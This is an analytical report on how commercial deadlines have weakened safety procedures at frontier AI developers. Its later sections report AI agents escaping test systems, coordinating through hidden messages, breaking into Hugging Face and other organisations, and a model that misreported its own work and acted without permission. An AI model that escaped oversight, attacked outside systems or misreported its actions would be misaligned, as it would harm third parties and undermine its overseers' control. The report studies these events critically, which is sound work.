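| Deviation reports | Clause 9.1: crew report non-conformities | **Present.** Employees may report violations (Preparedness Framework); remedial plan for breaches of the EU code (section 7.2) | **Present.** Staff report to the officer (section 4, item 1); Risk Reports list noteworthy deviations (section 3.3) |
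| Audit | Clause 12: internal audit every twelve months | **Partial.** Yearly assessment, with no requirement for independent assessors (section 7.2) | **Partial.** External review in some cases (section 3.6) |
| Certificate | Clause 13: issued by or for the flag state | **Absent.** Certificates cover information security only (section 3) | **Partial.** Private certificate for AI management, not for this policy |

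The largest gap is in overriding authority. At an AI developer, the evaluators know the most about a model's dangers, but only executives can stop its release. Some executives will use that power well, but executives also have the most to gain from an early launch.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a ship's designated person, but also approves the releases that staff might complain about. An Anthropic evaluator who thinks the officer approved a release too soon would need another way to report it, and the company says it expanded its internal reporting channels in February 2026.

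No government certifies either system, and inspectors would have little to certify them against. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. The institute wants to develop best practice with the companies rather than impose requirements, and that practice could later become the basis of formal technical standards. It is sensible to write standards before sending inspectors, as shipping did, but this leaves developers judging themselves in the meantime.

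### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also describe internal governance practices that ensure people carry this out.

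GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law and for the European rules. The legislature made it compulsory for companies to follow a kind of document they had invented themselves, an approach called management-based regulation. Before 2026, a manager who pressed an evaluator to skip a test in the published framework was ignoring company policy. He may now also be putting the company in breach of the law, which gives the evaluator a much better argument and gives the company's lawyers a reason to take her side.

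SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise of ten days' testing creates a legal risk every time the company is in a hurry, while a promise of "appropriate" testing creates almost none. The law sets no minimum for the length or difficulty of a test. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. Critics can then compare the versions, but no one outside the company has to agree to the change. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so a company can't safely keep a strict rule in public and ignore it in private.

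### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has much more detail on how a developer should organize itself. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and the code is a recognized way to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility:

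- Oversight of the company's risk management, by a board committee or similar body.
- Ownership of particular risks, by the executives whose work creates them, such as a head of research.
- Support and monitoring, by an executive who is not also in charge of research or product development.
- Assurance that the system works, by somebody such as a head of internal audit.

The third of these is the most useful against commercial pressure, because it gives the job of watching the risks to a senior person who isn't responsible for the launch. The role is like the designated person's, but held by an executive, though the code does not give that executive a veto.

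Signatories must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Computing power matters because evaluators often need the same scarce chips as the teams that train models or serve customers. A company that followed every other rule could still ruin a test by giving the evaluators too few chips to finish it.

The code's commitment on risk culture is unusually concrete for a rule about attitudes. It lists signs of a healthy culture, including leaders who communicate the framework clearly, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A company can also use anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to. Boeing had results from such a survey in 2016, but they did little good while they stayed inside the company, so regulators should probably ask to see survey results.

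In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assigns oversight under the code to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The framework does not identify the executive who monitors risk independently of research, or the head of assurance. The Irish board could presumably decline to offer a model in Europe, but it probably could not stop its American parent from training one.

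### ISO/IEC 42001 and the SaferAI framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is the closest thing to a certifiable safety management system for AI. It follows the same pattern as the ISO standards for quality and information security, and has most of the usual parts of a safety management system, including internal audits and a policy set by senior managers. Its suggested controls include a process for reporting concerns.

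The standard applies to any organization that develops or uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so it contains no thresholds for dangerous abilities and no rule about when to withhold a model. Each organization also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and this is apparently the "responsible AI" certification that The Korea Times counts among Anthropic's safety efforts. OpenAI says only that the standard informs its approach. Certification should make a company more likely to have working procedures, and the evidence on workplace injuries gives some reason to think it helps with everyday problems. But an auditor could certify that Anthropic has a process for deciding on releases without judging whether any release was wise. The company also pays the auditor, as a shipowner pays a classification society.

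SaferAI, a French non-profit, has proposed a more demanding system in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025), which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Named managers would be responsible for each risk, and a separate central team under a chief risk officer would challenge their decisions. Internal auditors independent of both would check that the arrangement works, and a board committee would oversee it. The separation is the valuable part, because a manager who wants a release would have to convince people whose job is to find fault with it.

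The proposal's timing may matter as much. Developers would decide how much risk they can tolerate, and do most of the planning, before the final training run, when nobody has announced a launch date or spent most of the money. A strict limit is easier to agree on at that stage, and staff could then rely on it when commercial pressure begins.

Nobody has tested whether this structure would make an AI developer safer, and Boeing had many of the same functions. SaferAI has used similar criteria to rate developers' published frameworks, and in July 2025 no company scored above 35 percent. Those ratings measure how closely the frameworks match SaferAI's idea of good practice. A company with a modest framework and a stubborn safety team might well manage risk better in practice than its score indicates.

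### What happened to OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety staff. In 2024, it dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI, and its AGI readiness team. In early 2026, it disbanded a mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July, it folded its safety organization back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

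OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, which is much of the work that the *Preparedness Framework* requires. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget apologized for repeating the original claim and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

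TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report and nobody disputes that senior staff now handle different risks separately. "Disbanded" is probably too strong a word, but the team lost its leader, Scandinaro, within six months of OpenAI hiring him from Anthropic in February. He stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's statement did not name a new head of preparedness, although its May framework lists the holder of that post among those who can propose changes.

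There is a reasonable case for the change. TNW notes that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central safety team, and that specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner. Diane Vaughan's work on *Challenger* and the FAA panel's report on Boeing suggest the opposite danger, that safety staff in the organization that has to deliver the product come under the same pressure as everyone else. The EU code allows specialists to work with engineers but also requires an executive outside research to monitor the risks. If OpenAI's head of safety now reports to the head of research, somebody else has to fill that role, and the company hasn't said publicly who.

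## When did commercial timetables prevail over safety procedures at AI developers?

Between 2022 and early 2026, AI developers gave users access to a model before a required review, cut safety testing to about a week, and published safety reports long after releasing the models they described. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued the company and its former staff had to testify under oath. Other companies may have worse records that have not come out in court.

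### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. In a 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some of his colleagues believed the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said the board rarely seemed to slow anything down.

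Microsoft's account of the test changed. In February 2023, it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". When Kokotajlo spoke out a year later, the company denied his claim. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this disputed claim was his only specific complaint, which was a fair reason for doubt at the time. But Microsoft later confirmed that it had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

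Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified under oath in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The missed review is among the best-supported facts in any of these cases, because Microsoft, which ran the test, has also admitted it.

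The evidence that commercial pressure drove the India test is weaker, because nobody has published an order or a deadline for it, so the motive is an inference. OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, and Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft also pressed for an early launch when it added GPT-4 to Bing for the wider public. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged it to move slowly because the chatbot's false and strange answers would take time to reduce, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

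Microsoft ran a small test of the chatbot without asking the safety board for permission, which the board could have refused. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained about the chatbot's behaviour in November 2022, months before a New York Times columnist's disturbing conversation with it made the front page. Small tests are meant to produce such warnings, but they are much less useful if the people responsible for reviewing the model don't know about them.

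OpenAI's directors did not know about "the breach" in India until an employee asked Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, about it as she was leaving a board meeting. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this account from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the breach. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that people had "completely ignored" it. Windows Central relays a similar account from the Wall Street Journal.

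The directors had another reason to distrust what they were told about the safety board. In winter 2022, Altman told them the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which also relies on the Journal. Toner has since said publicly that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

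Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost their board seats when he returned, so they have an interest in showing that they were right. OpenAI responds that an outside review found that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. But the company never published the review's report, and thezvi argues that the reviewers looked only for narrow criminal wrongdoing.

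### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing legal clearance

The closest thing to a documented order came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account didn't match Altman's.

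On this account, Altman told Murati that the rule didn't apply, citing the lawyers, rather than telling her to break it. That can work better than an order, because someone ordered to skip a review at least knows she is skipping one. Murati was senior enough to call the general counsel and ask. A junior evaluator who heard the same thing from her manager would probably have believed it, and would have had a harder time checking.

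The rule was also open to interpretation. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster, cheaper version of a model already on sale. Unless a rule requiring board review of "new models" defines the term, a busy executive can sincerely decide that an upgrade doesn't count. The three enhancements to GPT-4 raised the same problem.

Murati's sworn, first-hand testimony is stronger than most evidence about decisions inside AI companies. She now runs a competing company, but she publicly supported Altman's return in 2023, when the same claims would have hurt him most. She could testify only to what Altman told her, not to what he believed, and he may have misunderstood Kwon. Her account doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review, or that Altman wanted it to because of a launch date.

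Altman testified the following week. He rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", and argued that the company could not have raised enough money as a non-profit, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This may be a good defence of the company's structure, but it is irrelevant to whether he misled Murati about a safety review.

### One week to test GPT-4o

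OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates and outside auditors, if the risks were high enough. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had already chosen the launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

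The Wall Street Journal later reported that the safety staff had nine days, worked up to twenty hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Its sources said that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company didn't want to do it that way again.

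These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources, but they are unusually credible because the two sides agree on most of the facts. Both describe about a week of testing before a fixed date, but they disagree about whether that was enough. The framework set no minimum testing time, so a week of testing did not violate it.

Many of the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, but they objected because OpenAI had treated its own procedure as an afterthought. Their worry was reasonable even if the model was harmless, because normalization of deviance starts when a shortcut does no damage and people come to accept it as normal.

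It's less clear that the rush led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasiveness. But OpenAI's published safety report rated it "medium" for persuasion, which the framework allowed. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, so a future evaluator with the same concern would have no threshold to cite.

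The leaders who had the final say on the release had also chosen its date, and only the board could overrule them. Two weeks after the launch, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, which could only recommend decisions on safety for the company's projects. Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Fortune (2024) noted that his role might draw scrutiny because a departing safety leader, Jan Leike, had just accused the company of putting "shiny products" first. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI said the committee would have the authority to delay a release.

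Leike's superalignment team had run short of computing power. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. According to thezvi, four people who worked on or with the team told the New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 percent, and one researcher said most of that came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic.

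The company had made a public pledge but never turned it into a rule that somebody had to enforce, so this was not a departure from a safety procedure, as cutting required tests short to meet a deadline would be. Leike, who led the team, could appeal to one of the most senior people in the company, but he had nobody else to appeal to when she refused.

### From months to days in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. The sources blamed competition with other developers and the company's wish to release models faster.

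Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight that would once have taken a team weeks, so comparing days of testing with months does not show how many tests people ran.

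However, one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less when a tester notices something odd weeks into testing and needs another week to investigate it. This slower work is probably the first to be cut when the schedule is short.

The report's sources also said that OpenAI staff often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one the company released. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the final ones. The company may well be right in most cases, but an outsider would need to see the differences to judge, and would want to know who at OpenAI decides which differences are small enough to ignore.

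METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, tested o3 before its release but had no power to delay the release. It wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. This is stronger evidence of shorter testing than the Financial Times' unnamed sources because METR made the statement publicly under its own name, but it covers only METR's own tests.

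### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a major model, which describes the tests they ran and what they found. In several cases, the model came first:

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | About three weeks later |
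| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate report |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 |

Anybody can check these dates without relying on witnesses, but they show only that the report was late. A company that finished all its tests before release and then took three weeks to write up the results would be discourteous to outside researchers but would not harm anyone else. The dates would look the same if the company had released the model before testing it.

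Google said that its model was still experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But anybody who paid for Google's service could already use the model, and the experimental label didn't limit what they could do with it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, so it didn't need a separate card. Like the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, both explanations concern what the rule covers. In each case, the company avoids a deviation by deciding that the rule doesn't cover the model or the release.

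Grok 4 drew the harshest criticism. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called its release without any safety documentation reckless. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, another competitor, also objected. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results. At that point xAI had only a draft safety framework and had missed its own May deadline for a final one, so its staff had little in writing that they could have cited to delay the launch.

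No document or witness has established that a deadline caused xAI's delay, although the company was racing to catch up with larger developers. Musk, who ran it, would have been the obvious person to refuse a release. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted at the 2026 trial that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, even though xAI issues them. He may have known about the testing but not the name of the document. Still, it's hard to imagine an airline's accountable executive making the same admission about its safety reports.

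Publishing a report on a new frontier model was once voluntary, but California's SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to publish one by the time they release the model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, objected while at OpenAI to a deal with Microsoft that he thought made a safety promise meaningless. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI, and would help it instead. Amodei made this clause his top demand during the negotiations, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which meant Microsoft could stop OpenAI from keeping the promise. He said the provision betrayed 80 percent of the charter, according to the New Yorker's account quoted by thezvi. Altman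 denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, and would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

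Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.
- The science of testing had turned out to be too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- Some of the safeguards required for more advanced models, such as security against the most capable governments, were probably beyond any single company.

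Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage governments to make similar rules for everyone, but governments had moved slowly. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics replied that the promise was valuable only because Anthropic had made it alone, since a company doesn't need to promise to pause when pausing would do it little harm. Anthropic had known about its competitors in 2023, and it withdrew the commitment as its models became capable enough for the commitment to matter. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, praised the policy's emphasis on public reporting. But he told Time he worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

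Anthropic's stronger argument is that the tests are imprecise. If a rule depends on a measurement nobody can make, developers will argue about the result instead of pausing, and evaluators will be under pressure to find that a model is below the line. The argument about competitors may be true, but it is harder to accept from a company with a strong commercial reason to believe it. It also applies to every other developer, so if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

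The evidence for this case is very strong because Anthropic published the old policy, the new one and its reasons for the change. It also openly acknowledged the competitive pressure, which no other company in these cases did. The board of directors could have refused the change but approved it. No employee had to break a rule or be asked to by a manager. If a model outgrows its safeguards, an evaluator who wants training to stop can no longer cite a rule that requires it.

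On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would need to meet for its next major model, so that its protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later. Anthropic recorded the change in the public history of its policy. The old wording may have been unrealistic, because few companies can fully protect themselves from their own engineers. But even if the change was sensible, making it so soon before the company had to meet the standard looks bad.

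### Why deadlines leave more evidence than orders

None of these cases includes a written instruction to skip a safety test. The closest is Altman's assurance to Murati that a review was unnecessary. The public heard her sworn account two and a half years later, and only because Musk sued.

A manager can give an order in a corridor without leaving a record, and an employee who writes it down takes a risk. According to thezvi, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then a director, assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material on Altman's conduct, and was so afraid of Altman that he sent them to other directors as disappearing messages. If one of the most powerful people in the company took that precaution, the lack of documented orders is not proof that nobody gave any.

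Deadlines are harder to hide than orders because many people need to know about them. The company has to book the launch event, brief its customers and tell the testers when to finish. Journalists could reconstruct the schedule for GPT-4o from staff who had never seen an order, and anyone can compare a model's release date with that of its safety report. The known cases therefore probably overstate how much more common deadlines are than orders.

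Cases in which a short schedule reduced testing may well be more common than cases in which managers ordered testers to skip tests, because a company that gives testers a week has little need to tell them which ones to skip. Most of the people who shortened the work on GPT-4o seem to have thought they were doing their best in the time available, and they had no order to refuse. An investigator would learn more from finding out when the company set the launch date, when the testers received the final model, and when they had to finish than from searching for an incriminating email.

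## Do the pauses and withheld releases of 2026 show that the procedures bind?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training on its most advanced models and cancelled a planned release, and Anthropic delayed training new models by six weeks. Safety procedures may have stopped valuable work while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Or executives may have chosen to stop after public incidents, in which case these decisions would be little evidence of whether a junior employee could have stopped anything.

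The pauses and withheld releases of 2026 are mixed evidence that the procedures bind. A written rule probably influenced one of these decisions, and test results led to another. But senior managers seem to have made all of them, mostly after the public was already alarmed.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test system and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop them, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) worked out other dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* covers the final days.

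| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages on an internal server | Agents were still using the message board a month later |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted responders, who traced the activity to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw |
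| 18–19 July | Employees found clues in internal logs | OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact by about 20 July |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face called in the FBI, then disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

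It isn't clear that anyone was supposed to be watching the models under evaluation. According to The Decoder, they ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. People familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that it often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An employee told TIME that models had escaped from test systems before and that "we always try to patch them". The employee's account sounds like normalization of deviance. If staff treat each escape as a software fault to fix, they have no reason to ask whether the testing should stop.

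The most important decision here came on 27 June, when on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation but decided to continue. That they considered it suggests they had the power to stop the evaluation, or at least to recommend stopping it. If so, this is a rare documented case of frontline staff at an AI developer holding something like stop-work authority. Like the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon*, they had a warning and accepted a reassuring interpretation of it. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

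Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a deadline influenced that decision. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's technical report does not describe its employees' reasoning. In a second post, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz complains that the report contains little self-reflection about decision making and safety culture.

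The outside investigation could not fill this gap. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The investigation therefore did not cover the decisions made in May and June. After *Challenger*, by contrast, the commission questioned individual managers about what they had said and why.

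### Slow discovery and selective disclosure

Anthropic's researchers at first took the Hugging Face incident as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. In late July, the company disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies. Anthropic and its testing partner, the startup Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that the agents had breached three organizations.

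The agents therefore had internet access for about three months before Anthropic told the public. When two companies share a test system, each may assume that the other has checked the connection. A written procedure can easily solve this problem by naming the person who must confirm that the system is offline before each test. This doesn't require a manager to resist a deadline, although somebody in a hurry might skip the check. In September, Anthropic disclosed another case that it had missed.

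OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but decided not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which relays Reuters. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be right under the definition it was using, but this is another case of a company avoiding a duty by deciding that an event falls outside it. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them.

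On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI must disclose the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer. The deadlines are an improvement because somebody can check whether OpenAI meets them, but each deadline depends on how the company classifies the case, and the most serious cases are likely to be the most complex.

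### The August pause

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said it did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

This is the best evidence that a written rule had some force. Because the framework's Critical rule applies during development, OpenAI couldn't keep training and add protections before the launch. But the early evidence about Astra and the public embarrassment of Hugging Face arrived within weeks of each other. Without the embarrassment, OpenAI might still have followed the rule, or it might have judged the evidence too weak to act on.

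During the pause, staff strengthened the research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Meeting the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no dollar figure, but it estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by 20 percent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the pause with Meta's faster pace.

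OpenAI set clearer conditions for resuming small jobs than large ones. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to systems that met the new security standards. The largest training run would stay on hold while smaller runs produced "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model did what its developers intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It later said it restarted the run on 28 August, and AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September. The pause was probably expensive, but it delayed the product by weeks at most.

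### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, OpenAI had taken at least a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

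OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's August rule on uncleared alarms covered only the affected activity, so the wider pause looks like an executive decision. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, so the trigger is less certain than the timing suggests.

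OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later cited the pause as a decision that had hurt the company competitively and that was made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

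The pause may have cost OpenAI less than it appears. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was already short of computing power because so many customers were using Astra, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position could use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve its customers. This makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice revenue for safety, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had a hidden motive, and 11 days is a long time for a company to stop work on its most valuable models.

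OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, without relying on each research team to build its own. When staff are under pressure, the speed matters less than who is allowed to give the instruction. If only a research director can give it, an on-call engineer still has to persuade the director first.

The company also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Faster alarms help only if staff are willing to stop the work in response, and when an alarm went off on 27 June, staff decided to carry on.

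### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision was separate from the 11-day pause, since the company said the model was not among those it had stopped training. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

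Of all the decisions in 2026, this is the one most clearly linked to ordinary testing by staff. The Journal reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the release did not go ahead. Unlike in the July incident, no outsider had been hurt and nobody had exposed the problem.

It's less clear that the tests went against OpenAI's commercial interests. Altman told CNBC that the decision to withhold the model was in the "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its results or does things nobody asked for, so an ordinary software company might have withheld it too. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that fails a test for a danger they would never notice, such as helping somebody make a weapon.

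The timing also made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. But the decision left Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered the leading model, with one fewer rival in October. He welcomed the decision and suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next major model for a while in response.

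Neither Jain nor Altman mentioned a score the model had to reach. Without one, a future manager could decide that similar results were good enough.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic delayed by six weeks the pre-training of new frontier models, the first long stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to InfoCom, the company said it made the decision independently of any security incidents. A spokesperson said pre-training for one recent model was delayed to allow for more security. Anthropic had also written on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

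If Anthropic's account of the six-week delay is accurate, it is good evidence against the view that companies stop only when the public is watching. But the delay is also the hardest of these decisions for an outsider to judge. Developers rarely announce when pre-training will begin, so nobody outside can compare the plan with what happened or rule out an ordinary delay, such as one caused by late chips. The delay also came before training began, when a developer gives up least by waiting.

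### OpenAI's autumn requirements

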